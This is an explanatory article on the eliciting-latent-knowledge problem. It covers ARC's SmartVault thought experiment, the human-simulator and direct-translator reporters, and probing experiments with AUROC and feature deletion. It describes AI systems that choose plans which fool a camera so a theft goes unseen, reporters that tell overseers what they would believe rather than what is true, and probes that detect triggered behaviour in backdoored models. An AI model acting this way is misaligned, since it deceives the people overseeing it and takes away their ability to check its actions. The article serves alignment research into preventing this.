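# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge, and what probing experiments have shown about it

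## Predictors, reporters and probes

Developers often train AI systems to answer questions by showing them answers that people have labelled right or wrong. A system trained this way might learn to report what it has worked out about the world, or it might learn to give the answer a person would give. As long as people label correctly, both strategies produce the same answers.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of getting the first kind of answer in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, usually shortened to ELK. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, and they distinguish a predictor from a reporter. The predictor is a network trained to forecast something, such as what a camera will show next or which word comes next in a text. The reporter answers questions about what the predictor has worked out. In ARC's set-up,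 the reporter is an extra output "head" that shares all of the predictor's computation except the last stage, where it produces an answer instead of a video. A fine-tuned copy of the model or a small classifier attached from outside can also serve as a reporter. In ARC's terms, a direct translator is a reporter that answers from the predictor's own picture of the situation, while a human simulator gives the answer that a person who saw the same evidence would believe.

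A language model may not give a true answer when asked a question in plain words. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short statement of the problem from an open research group, explains why. Pre-training rewards a model for continuing text as people would, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation may not be the true one. Much of the experimental work therefore examines the numbers inside the network instead of the model's reply.

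### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up which noun the pronoun stands for. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

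$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the vector after layer 12 is the original word vector plus what the twelve layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and the numbers in it activations.

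After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. A user sees only the result of that step. To find out what the model has computed about a whole statement, such as "The Danube flows through Vienna", researchers usually examine the last token's vector, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can contain information from all the tokens.

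### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer and outputs a guess about some property of the input, for example whether a statement is true. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, together with a constant:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score $s$ to a number between 0 and 1, and the verdict is "true" if $p$ is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 with a constant of −0.1. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, and the verdict is "true". A probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B would have 4,096 weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a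 statement's activations lie along it.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained each probe separately, without altering the network. Researchers still commonly fit one probe per layer and compare them, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) do in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

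Supervised probes get their weights from labelled examples. Logistic regression adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the labels as probable as possible. The loss is $-\log p$ for each true statement and $-\log(1-p)$ for each false one, and the fitting procedure minimises the average loss, usually with a small penalty on large weights. Difference in means needs no fitting procedure. It subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones, so that $w \propto \mu_1 - \mu_0$. This takes little computation and is hard to get wrong, but it ignores how much activations vary among statements of the same kind. If one activation varies greatly with sentence length, and the true statements in the sample happen to be slightly longer, that activation gets a large weight and adds mostly noise to the score.

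Unsupervised probes look for a direction without using labels, often with principal component analysis (PCA). If each statement's activations are plotted as a point, a few thousand statements form a cloud. PCA finds the line along which the cloud is longest, then the longest line at right angles to the first, and so on. The first line, called the top principal component, follows whatever makes the statements differ most, which in raw activations may well be topic or wording. One of the probes that Mallen and colleagues test reduces this problem by taking each question with two opposite answers (a contrast pair), subtracting one set of activations from the other, and running PCA on the differences. Both members of the pair share a topic, so the subtraction largely cancels it. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method from 2022, also works on contrast pairs.

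However, neither unsupervised method determines which end of the line means "true". Mallen and colleagues use labelled examples to decide, and flip the sign of the probe's weights if it ranks those examples worse than chance.

### Scoring a probe with AUROC

The share of correct verdicts depends on where the threshold is set, so a badly placed threshold can make a good probe look poor. Most studies in this field therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true statements that a classifier accepts against the share of false ones it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The following example uses five statements with invented scores.

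| Statement | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows through Vienna. | true | 0.92 |
| Copper conducts electricity. | true | 0.71 |
| Spiders are insects. | false | 0.55 |
| A tomato is botanically a fruit. | true | 0.40 |
| The Moon is larger than the Earth. | false | 0.13 |

Three true and two false statements make six pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in every pair except the one where the tomato statement scores below the spider statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, although the number of correct verdicts does: the probe gets three of the five right with a threshold of 0.5 and four with a threshold of 0.6. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 is also informative, because it means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

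*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this measure to compare directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes that give less weight to directions along which statements of the same kind vary widely scored 0.96 to 0.98. The plain difference in means scored 0.60 to 0.89 on the same held-out texts, so the choice of fitting method can matter considerably even when the activations are identical.

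### Training data and different data

A high AUROC shows that a probe performs well on one collection of statements, but it may not perform as well on another. The same problem arises when judging what a person has learned. Suppose a woman starts a job in an unfamiliar town, and for two weeks she walks to the office a few steps behind a colleague who lives on her street. She arrives on time all ten days. She may have learned the way, or she may have learned to follow the colleague. Another hundred such mornings would not show which, but a morning when the colleague turns off towards the dentist would, because she would have to find the office on her own.

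The training distribution is the kind of case a system learns from, and the test distribution is the kind it is later used or examined on. Researchers routinely hold back part of their data and test on that. This catches a system that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't address the problem of the colleague, who is also there on the held-back mornings.

Christiano and colleagues apply this reasoning to reporters. If people label every training question correctly, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers to those questions and have the same training loss, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. If people sometimes err, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their errors.

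Probes have the same weakness. Mallen and colleagues point out that when a model answers correctly throughout the training set, the correct answer is always the same as what the model is about to output, so a probe trained on those labels may have learned to detect either. Two probes with similar scores may also have found different things, and can then disagree on another test. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of how language models fail on medical questions, classified the failures with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy using weight vectors that pointed in clearly different directions.

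### Information present and information used

High accuracy on new data shows that a probe can recover a property from a network's activations, but not whether later layers use that property.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can recover a property that does not help a network with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did barely better on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training. When networks started from random vectors instead, probes reached only 60 to 63%.

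Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from the probe itself. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% as they moved the probes up through its random layers. To account for the probe's contribution, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label, which only the probe itself can learn. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, which they call selectivity, indicates how much the network contributed. Linear probes tend to be more selective than more complex ones, which is a good reason to prefer them.

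One way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to delete it and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Before the deletion, probes could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, against 59% for always guessing the most common label. Deleting this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. (The figure is so high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.) Probes identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only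 to 90%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much deleting a property hurt word prediction.

The probe must be refitted repeatedly because deleting a single probe direction does not remove the information the probe read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this, so a small effect from one deletion is no evidence that the network ignores the property. Barez and colleagues add that even a thorough deletion with no effect is inconclusive, since the network may have a second route to the same output.

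For truth, the overlap between what probes read and what models use seems real but small. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer falsely. They split the activations into some 16,000 features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 11 to 14% of the top features on one list were also at the top of the other. Deleting the shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split by adding directions to the activations instead of deleting features. When side effects on unrelated text were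 equal, their best truth probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, although it was a much better detector.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that separates true statements from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model determines the truth of a statement early on, even when later layers produce a falsehood. The accuracy is not enough to establish this, because the classifier could have found a direction that later layers do not use, or one that tracks something correlated with truth in the test set, such as what most people would say.

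A probe can still be useful if the network doesn't rely on the direction it reads. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Simple linear probes picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, and for that purpose it was enough that the information was present. But the experimenters knew which cases were triggered and could check the probes' results. ELK concerns questions on which nobody can run that check, so trust in a probe has to rest on something besides its score. Evidence that the network depends on the direction is one of the few things available.

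## 2021: the human simulator derived from a thought experiment

Nobody had observed a human simulator when ARC described one. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had worked towards the idea in blog posts in the spring and summer of 2021. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he imagines an AI that learns two jobs at once, such as making money for its owner and answering the owner's questions about what is going on. The trainers choose questions that people can answer reliably and train the AI on the answers. Suppose the AI then infers that executives of two companies have been in talks for a month, expects a merger, and buys a stock as a result. Christiano wants it to mention the merger and the talks when the owner asks.

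Two policies would do well on the training questions. The first, which Christiano calls the intended policy, is an early version of the direct translator. The second, the instrumental policy, gives whichever answer will score well, in the simplest case by acting as a human simulator. He saw two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, predictable labelling mistakes favour a system that imitates people. Second, an AI that already has to forecast human behaviour can reuse that machinery, whereas it may have to build new machinery to translate its own picture of the world into words. Many machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected smart enough models to generalise honestly anyway, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

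He describes a candidate in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), and it arises even if the AI has no other reason to model people. A person pictures the world in terms of familiar things such as cats, cameras and rooms. Write $s$ for a possible course of events in that picture, $P$ for how plausible the person finds each one, and $O(s)$ for what a camera would record. After watching a video $\omega$, an ideally careful person answers a question $q$ as follows:

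$$\mathrm{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

In words, the person considers every course of events that could have produced the video, weighs them by plausibility, and reads off the answer. The AI has its own picture of the world, with its own $s'$, $P'$ and $O'$, and perhaps no concept of a cat. Christiano wants it to draw its conclusions in its own terms and only then translate them, using a dictionary $c$ from its picture to the person's:

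$$\mathrm{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\;c\big(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega)\big)\big)$$

Suppose someone has hacked the camera so that it shows a cat when the room is empty. The dictionary translates the AI's "hacked camera" into the person's "hacked camera". HumanAnswer uses the video instead, so it answers that there is a cat. Christiano feared that training would favour HumanAnswer because it requires only $P$ and $O$, while IntendedAnswer requires the dictionary, which might be very complicated. He didn't think human cognition works this way, but he meant the case to isolate a difficulty that more realistic settings would share.

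Others worked on these ideas with him over the following months. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) lists many problems with his first proposed remedy. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* records a week of work on the mismatch problem, and its author has since marked it obsolete because of ARC's report.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues posted that report on 14 December 2021. It uses a diamond in place of the cat. The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and many sensors and motors for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI operates it.

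The AI starts with the current camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, such as locking one door and opening another. A predictor forecasts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. Another model, trained on people's judgements of such videos, rates how good the outcome looks in that video. The AI repeats this for many action sequences and carries out the one with the best rating.

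People can follow the simplest action sequences, but most are far too complicated, so people have to judge them by the predicted video alone. One sequence might keep the diamond on its pedestal, and another might replace it with a fake or let a thief take it while the camera shows a false picture. If the videos look the same, people will give the sequences the same rating, and if actually protecting the diamond is difficult, the search may well select a sequence that only appears to protect it.

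Christiano and colleagues favour adding cameras to make tampering harder, but they don't want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat them all, and partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. They would rather use the information inside the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, its computation must in some way reflect the tampering. When the owner asks "Is the diamond still in the room?", an honest reporter would answer "no", and the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

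To train the reporter, the owner needs questions with known answers. ARC's first proposal is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can see everything that happens. The AI may try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that people still label those scenarios correctly. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy scenarios will stay honest on hard ones.

### What each reporter computes

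Whether that hope is justified depends on how the predictor works internally. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that it uses a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "thief enters" to "alarm sounds" means that the chance of an alarm depends on whether a thief has entered. Once the values of some variables are known, the rules of probability give the chances for the others, a calculation called inference.

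The predictor's Bayes net has variables for the vault's actions, the part of the video before them, and the part after them. It also has many variables that no camera records, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the actions and the first part of the video to their actual values, infers the other variables, and outputs the second part. The people who label the training data also have a Bayes net, with its own variables. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the other variables, and answer questions using whichever variables are relevant.

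A direct translator computes each of the person's variables from the predictor's variables. For example, a person may think of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is, checks which of the person's categories includes that point, and answers accordingly.

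A human simulator takes three things from the predictor: the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the predictor's forecast of the second part of the video. It runs the person's inference on these and ignores everything else the predictor has inferred.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the AI is considering a plan in which a thief carries the diamond to a van while the camera plays a recording from the previous afternoon. The shadows in the recording are slightly off, but no viewer would notice. The predictor's variables place the diamond in the van with probability 0.97. Because the van is outside the vault, the direct translator answers "no" with 97% confidence.

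The human simulator starts from the forecast video, which shows a diamond on a pedestal. Before watching, the person thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a thief gets the diamond. The action sequence means nothing to the person, who puts the chance of a faked picture at 1 in 1,000 whether or not there is a theft. If the diamond is in place, the camera shows it either way. If it is gone, the camera shows a diamond only when someone has faked the picture. The chance that it is gone, given the video, is therefore

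$$\frac{0.01\times 0.001}{0.01\times 0.001+0.99\times 1}\approx 0.00001$$

and the human simulator answers "yes" with 99.999% confidence. There is no slip in the person's reasoning. More careful inference from the same evidence and the same beliefs would give the same wrong answer, because the fact that matters is in the part of the predictor's computation that the human simulator ignores.

The table gives both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still in the room?" in this scenario and two easier ones.

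| Scenario | Forecast video | Where the predictor places the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest camera | Diamond on its pedestal | On its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Visible tampering | A thief puts up a picture of the diamond, which tears and reveals an empty pedestal | In the van | No | No |
| Invisible tampering | Diamond on its pedestal | In the van | No | Yes |

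Only invisible tampering produces a disagreement case, a question on which a direct translator and a human simulator give different answers. It is also the only scenario in which the owner needs the reporter, since the video is enough in the other two. An owner who relied on a human simulator would still have the original problem of an AI that gets good ratings for plans that fool the camera.

### Scoring both reporters on 1,000 scenarios

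If a training set had 1,000 correctly labelled scenarios, 800 with an accurate camera and 200 with visible tampering, both reporters would get all 1,000 right. Adding a million more scenarios of the same two kinds would not distinguish the two reporters.

If ten of the honest-camera scenarios are replaced with invisible tampering, the labeller sees a diamond in each and writes "yes". The human simulator also answers "yes", so it still agrees with all 1,000 labels. The direct translator correctly answers "no", so it agrees with only 990, and training counts the other ten as errors. If each reporter puts 99% probability on the answer it gives, the average loss is about 0.010 for the human simulator and 0.056 for the direct translator. Training reduces the loss, so it now favours the human simulator, because it penalises the direct translator for correct answers that contradict the labeller's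 mistakes.

This happens only with mistakes that a reporter can predict. If the labeller had pressed the wrong key at random ten times, neither reporter would have matched those labels and both would have scored 990. Christiano and colleagues therefore write that learning the direct translator in some sense requires "zero systematic error". They cite the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier treated such errors as a central difficulty for sufficiently powerful AI.

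They nevertheless treat label errors as a secondary problem, and their reasons seem sound. The direct translator and the human simulator would fit perfect labels equally well, so cleaning the data can't solve the problem by itself. A training method that preferred the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a small number of mistakes. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. With 10,000 examples, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do. With a billion, the labellers might have to reduce it to one in a billion, which the report suggests may be achievable if they label only when they are confident and an AI critic points out ways they could be wrong. That is an optimistic view of human labelling, and later experimenters have tested the effect of errors by training reporters on labels with deliberate mistakes.

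If the labels are perfect, which solution training finds depends on something other than the score. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the AI as choosing for inscrutable reasons or flipping a coin. Researchers call a training procedure's tendency to find some solutions more readily than others its inductive bias, and many expect it to favour simple solutions. Honest translation is not necessarily simpler than imitating a whole person, though it may sound simpler.

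Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor keeps track of individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell "D" that moves diagonally. To say whether there is a D at some place, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D, while the human simulator needs only the people's beliefs about how objects behave. The description of an object's cell pattern grows in proportion to its number of cells, but the description of its behaviour grows more slowly, so the human simulator may be simpler for large enough objects.

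The report's argument deliberately leaves out Christiano's earlier worry that an AI could reuse a model of people it already has, because stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people wouldn't stop it from building its own. Much of the rest of the report considers richer training data and penalties that might favour the direct translator, and describes a way each could fail.

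### The builder and the breaker

ARC found these failures by playing a game, which Christiano had described in *My research methodology* (2021) as alternating between a plausible algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. In the report, a "builder" proposes a training strategy, such as training on questions that people can answer with confidence. A "breaker" replies with a test case, such as a predictor and a person who use different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find a new case. Otherwise the builder has to propose a new strategy.

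The builder can sometimes show that a failure story is impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano tells a story in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it in terms of atoms. He then notices that the story is impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. He repairs the story by letting the AI reason about some things at a higher level, though still in terms unfamiliar to people, and the difficulty returns.

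Christiano and colleagues exclude contrived failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", because ordinary ways of discouraging needless complexity would prevent them. For any other failure, the breaker has to show that the model gives a bad answer despite having the knowledge to give a better one. The model must understand the question, which it counts as doing if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved. Its answer must also be clearly wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years has done so. ARC leaves out such borderline cases and calls what remains the narrow version of the problem.

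A single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, even one that might work well in other cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* applied the same standard to a public contest, offering $5,000 for any strategy that handled all the existing counterexamples, so that the breaker had to come up with a new one.

### When a model "knows" something

The breaker also has to show that the model knows its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until somebody has solved the problem. They use a list of informal criteria, and regard an example that clearly meets all of them as compelling evidence against a strategy. Applied to the theft in the van, the criteria come to this:

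- The question has a plain meaning and concerns something in the world, namely where the diamond is.
- The reporter's answer and the better answer are very different.
- The diamond's location has effects that people roughly understand, such as what a working camera shows.
- The AI understands how people use the words, and answers correctly where people can work out the truth.
- The diamond's location matters for the predictor's own task, so that the best forecast depends on it.
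- Some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the location, and the predictor forecasts better because of this.
- In this particular scenario, the same feature makes the forecast fit the actual world much better than a world in which the diamond was safe.

The shadows in the recording matter because of the last criterion. The predictor forecasts the previous afternoon's shadows, which would be a mistake if the diamond were safe and the camera live. If the recording matched the live picture exactly, the forecast would be equally good whether the diamond was safe or stolen, and the example would not meet the criterion. ARC could still say that the predictor knew about the theft, since the criteria aren't necessary conditions, but the case would be less clear.

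A successful probe is not enough to show that a network meets the criteria. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy recovered verb tense from networks trained on a task where tense was no help. Those networks contained the information but did not know the tense in the sense the criteria define, because tracking it did not reduce their loss. The breaker in a thought experiment can stipulate that the predictor depends on the diamond's location, but an experimenter has to find evidence of that dependence in a real network. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to test their criteria in an arbitrary situation. They leave the decision to human judgement and argue that this does little harm for now, because the existing strategies fail even in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knows.

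### Theory before experiment

ARC's main stated reason for studying the worst case is that a method that depends on people catching an AI's mistakes may work until the AI surpasses them in some important field, then quickly stop working with little warning. According to Christiano and colleagues, models in 2021 were too weak for many of the relevant experiments, and there might not be much time between when such experiments became easy and when people urgently needed the results. They also argue that theory is fast, because a researcher can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one.

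Christiano and colleagues accept the obvious objection that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. They expect a real predictor to combine rough rules, correlations, several kinds of model and methods nobody has thought of. But a Bayes-net predictor is logically and physically possible, so an acceptable strategy would have to work even if the predictor were one, "regardless of how likely that is". This answers the objection only for someone who already accepts the worst-case standard.

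They have other replies for everyone else. A realistic predictor would probably still do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, and it would be odd for a training method to succeed with messy predictors and fail with a tidy one. Christiano had similarly argued in *My research methodology* that a larger and messier model is more likely to have *some* part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. Messiness might still affect how large a predictor can get before a method fails. The report gives the deliberately crude example of a method that works for tidy predictors with up to a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and for messy ones with up to a trillion. These replies are plausible, but in 2021 they were judgements about how networks reason, without measurements to support them.

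ARC's argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that the possibility of a human simulator is enough to worry them. They give probabilities only for their own research. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, modestly describes the main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard and important.

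In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. He gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. A few months later, he proposed a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). The test uses a language model trained on plenty of English and French text but few translations. The experimenter trains it to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the literal meaning of their words, then asks about their tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so it has the relevant knowledge, and bilingual speakers can check whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

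Christiano guessed that honesty about grammar and word meanings would not carry over to tone on its own, but that it might if the experimenter also rewarded plausible answers about tone. He expected systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to fail for more mundane reasons than being a human simulator, though he thought the instrumental policy would eventually be a severe problem. Success would also be hard to interpret, because a language model has already read many honest explanations of French, and no such explanations exist for questions that nobody can answer. He suggested trying the experiment on a system that plays the video game StarCraft and has never read anything about it, so that it could not copy its explanations from people.

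## 2021 to 2026: attempts to rule out the human simulator on paper

The direct translator and the human simulator fit the SmartVault's training data equally well. Getting the direct translator therefore requires changing the data or changing which reporters training favors. Christiano and colleagues try three changes to the data and five to what training favors, and describe a counterexample to each. In most of the counterexamples, the breaker modifies the human simulator just enough that the new strategy does not rule it out.

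### Better labels

In ARC's first proposal, the person who labels a scenario knows only the video and a list of actions. Somebody who knows more could supply the labels instead. A trusted operator could run the vault by hand, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and hacks the camera through number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the picture. A reporter that simulates the observer now answers wrongly in training, while a direct translator answers correctly, so the training set now contains cases where the two disagree and the label can be trusted.

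The breaker responds with a more thorough human simulator. It works out what a person would conclude after checking every possibility people can conceive of, including number 9, rather than imitating one observer with limited patience. It misses the operator's trick only when the trick is too obscure for the predictor as well, and then the direct translator is wrong too. The two reporters therefore perform equally well again throughout training. They disagree once a more capable AI runs the vault and exploits something nobody understands, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

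People could try to close that gap by learning what the AI has learned. Several proposals would train AI assistants to help with this, for example by breaking hard problems into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work and are honest, but object that this approach may take too much computation. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to reduce the loss, may find useful patterns with far less computation than it would take to explain them. Training a successor to AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC accepts only solutions that need at most slightly more computation than training the AI without any safeguard, because developers would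 be tempted to skip anything that needed more. Within that limit, people may still understand less than the predictor, and a reporter that simulates people as well informed as the limit allows would miss tampering that they couldn't understand.

Imitative generalization, the most speculative of the data strategies, uses gradient descent to search for the change to a person's understanding of the world that would let them predict the videos best. People then adopt that change, operate the vault with their improved understanding, and label the results.

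But the best picture for prediction may not contain a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the video perfectly without knowing how to say where the diamond was. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world. The report compares it to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in. We could watch the code run and might work out within a few years which parts of the data correspond to people and chairs, even if discovering the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. However, ARC has no general account of how people would recognise the right correspondence, and training a network to find it from labelled examples could produce a human simulator again.

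The usual examples of such a mismatch come from physics, where people describe the world in terms of solid objects and an AI represents it in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues consider these examples useful but unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches that are hard for anyone to describe neatly, and note that researchers already recognise only some of the computation inside large language models. They are very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from mismatches, and say it could be 50% or 5%. Much of the rest might come from networks that do their own learning or planning.

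### Penalising complexity

The other option is to leave the labels alone and penalise something about how the reporter computes its answers. Training then minimises

$$L(\text{reporter})+\lambda R(\text{reporter})$$

where $L$ is the loss on the labelled questions, $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, $L$ is the same for both reporters, so training should prefer whichever has the smaller $R$. The technical name for $R$ is a regularizer.

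An obvious choice for $R$ is complexity, which ARC's sketch of the method measures by the sum of the squared weights. A human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, even if it only answers one question. A direct translator only has to specify which parts of the predictor's computation correspond to "diamond" and "room". Training a separate reporter for each question would increase the translator's advantage, since each translator would need only a few concepts.

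However, as in the Game of Life example, direct translation can become more complicated than human simulation, because only the direct translator has to grow more complex as the predictor does. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room, and a human simulator takes 10 million bits to specify. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator might take 1 million bits. If it represents atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms make up a person, which might take 6 million. If it represents the fields of fundamental physics, the translator might take 20 million, and the complexity penalty would favour the human simulator. These numbers are invented, but the progression from objects to fields is ARC's. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example isn't realistic and that the progression can't go on forever, because the physical world is only finitely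 complex. They think existing networks are already complicated enough for translation to be difficult.

This counterexample depends on how hard it is to read the truth from a particular network, which researchers can investigate. A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be, and too simple to contain a model of a person. If such a probe gives true answers, the truth was easy to read from that network, at least for those questions.

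A probe can still act as a human simulator if the network has already computed what a person would say, because the probe then only has to read off the result. ARC sets this possibility aside in its main argument, although its report says that such reuse seems almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. The worry is more pressing for language models, because they learn by predicting what people write. Reading "what people would say" might take no more weights than reading "what is true", in which case a complexity penalty would not favor the truthful probe.

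### Penalising computation and late variables

A penalty on computation time has a similar motivation. The human simulator has to draw conclusions from the video for every question, while the direct translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But the lookup might be slow too, with 10 trillion variables to search. Christiano and colleagues still find this penalty more promising than the one on complexity, because the human simulator's task can be made harder. If the training scenarios contained problems that were very hard to solve from the video but easy to solve from the predictor's state, the direct translator would be faster. An encrypted message wouldn't help, since the predictor couldn't decipher it either. The report doesn't say how to find suitable problems and leaves the idea open.

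A more specific penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor works out the diamond's location before it produces the forecast video. The direct translator needs only the location, while the human simulator needs the video. ARC therefore proposes penalizing the reporter for all the computation that went into the activations it reads. In an ordinary network, this is similar to attaching a reporter to every layer and preferring those attached to earlier layers. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading the predictor's inputs and redoing the work itself.

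In the visible-tampering scenario, a thief uses a picture to hide the theft of the diamond, but the picture later tears. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has reached the theft. The person's belief depends on whether the picture tears, so the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked that out, and the penalty therefore favours the direct translator.

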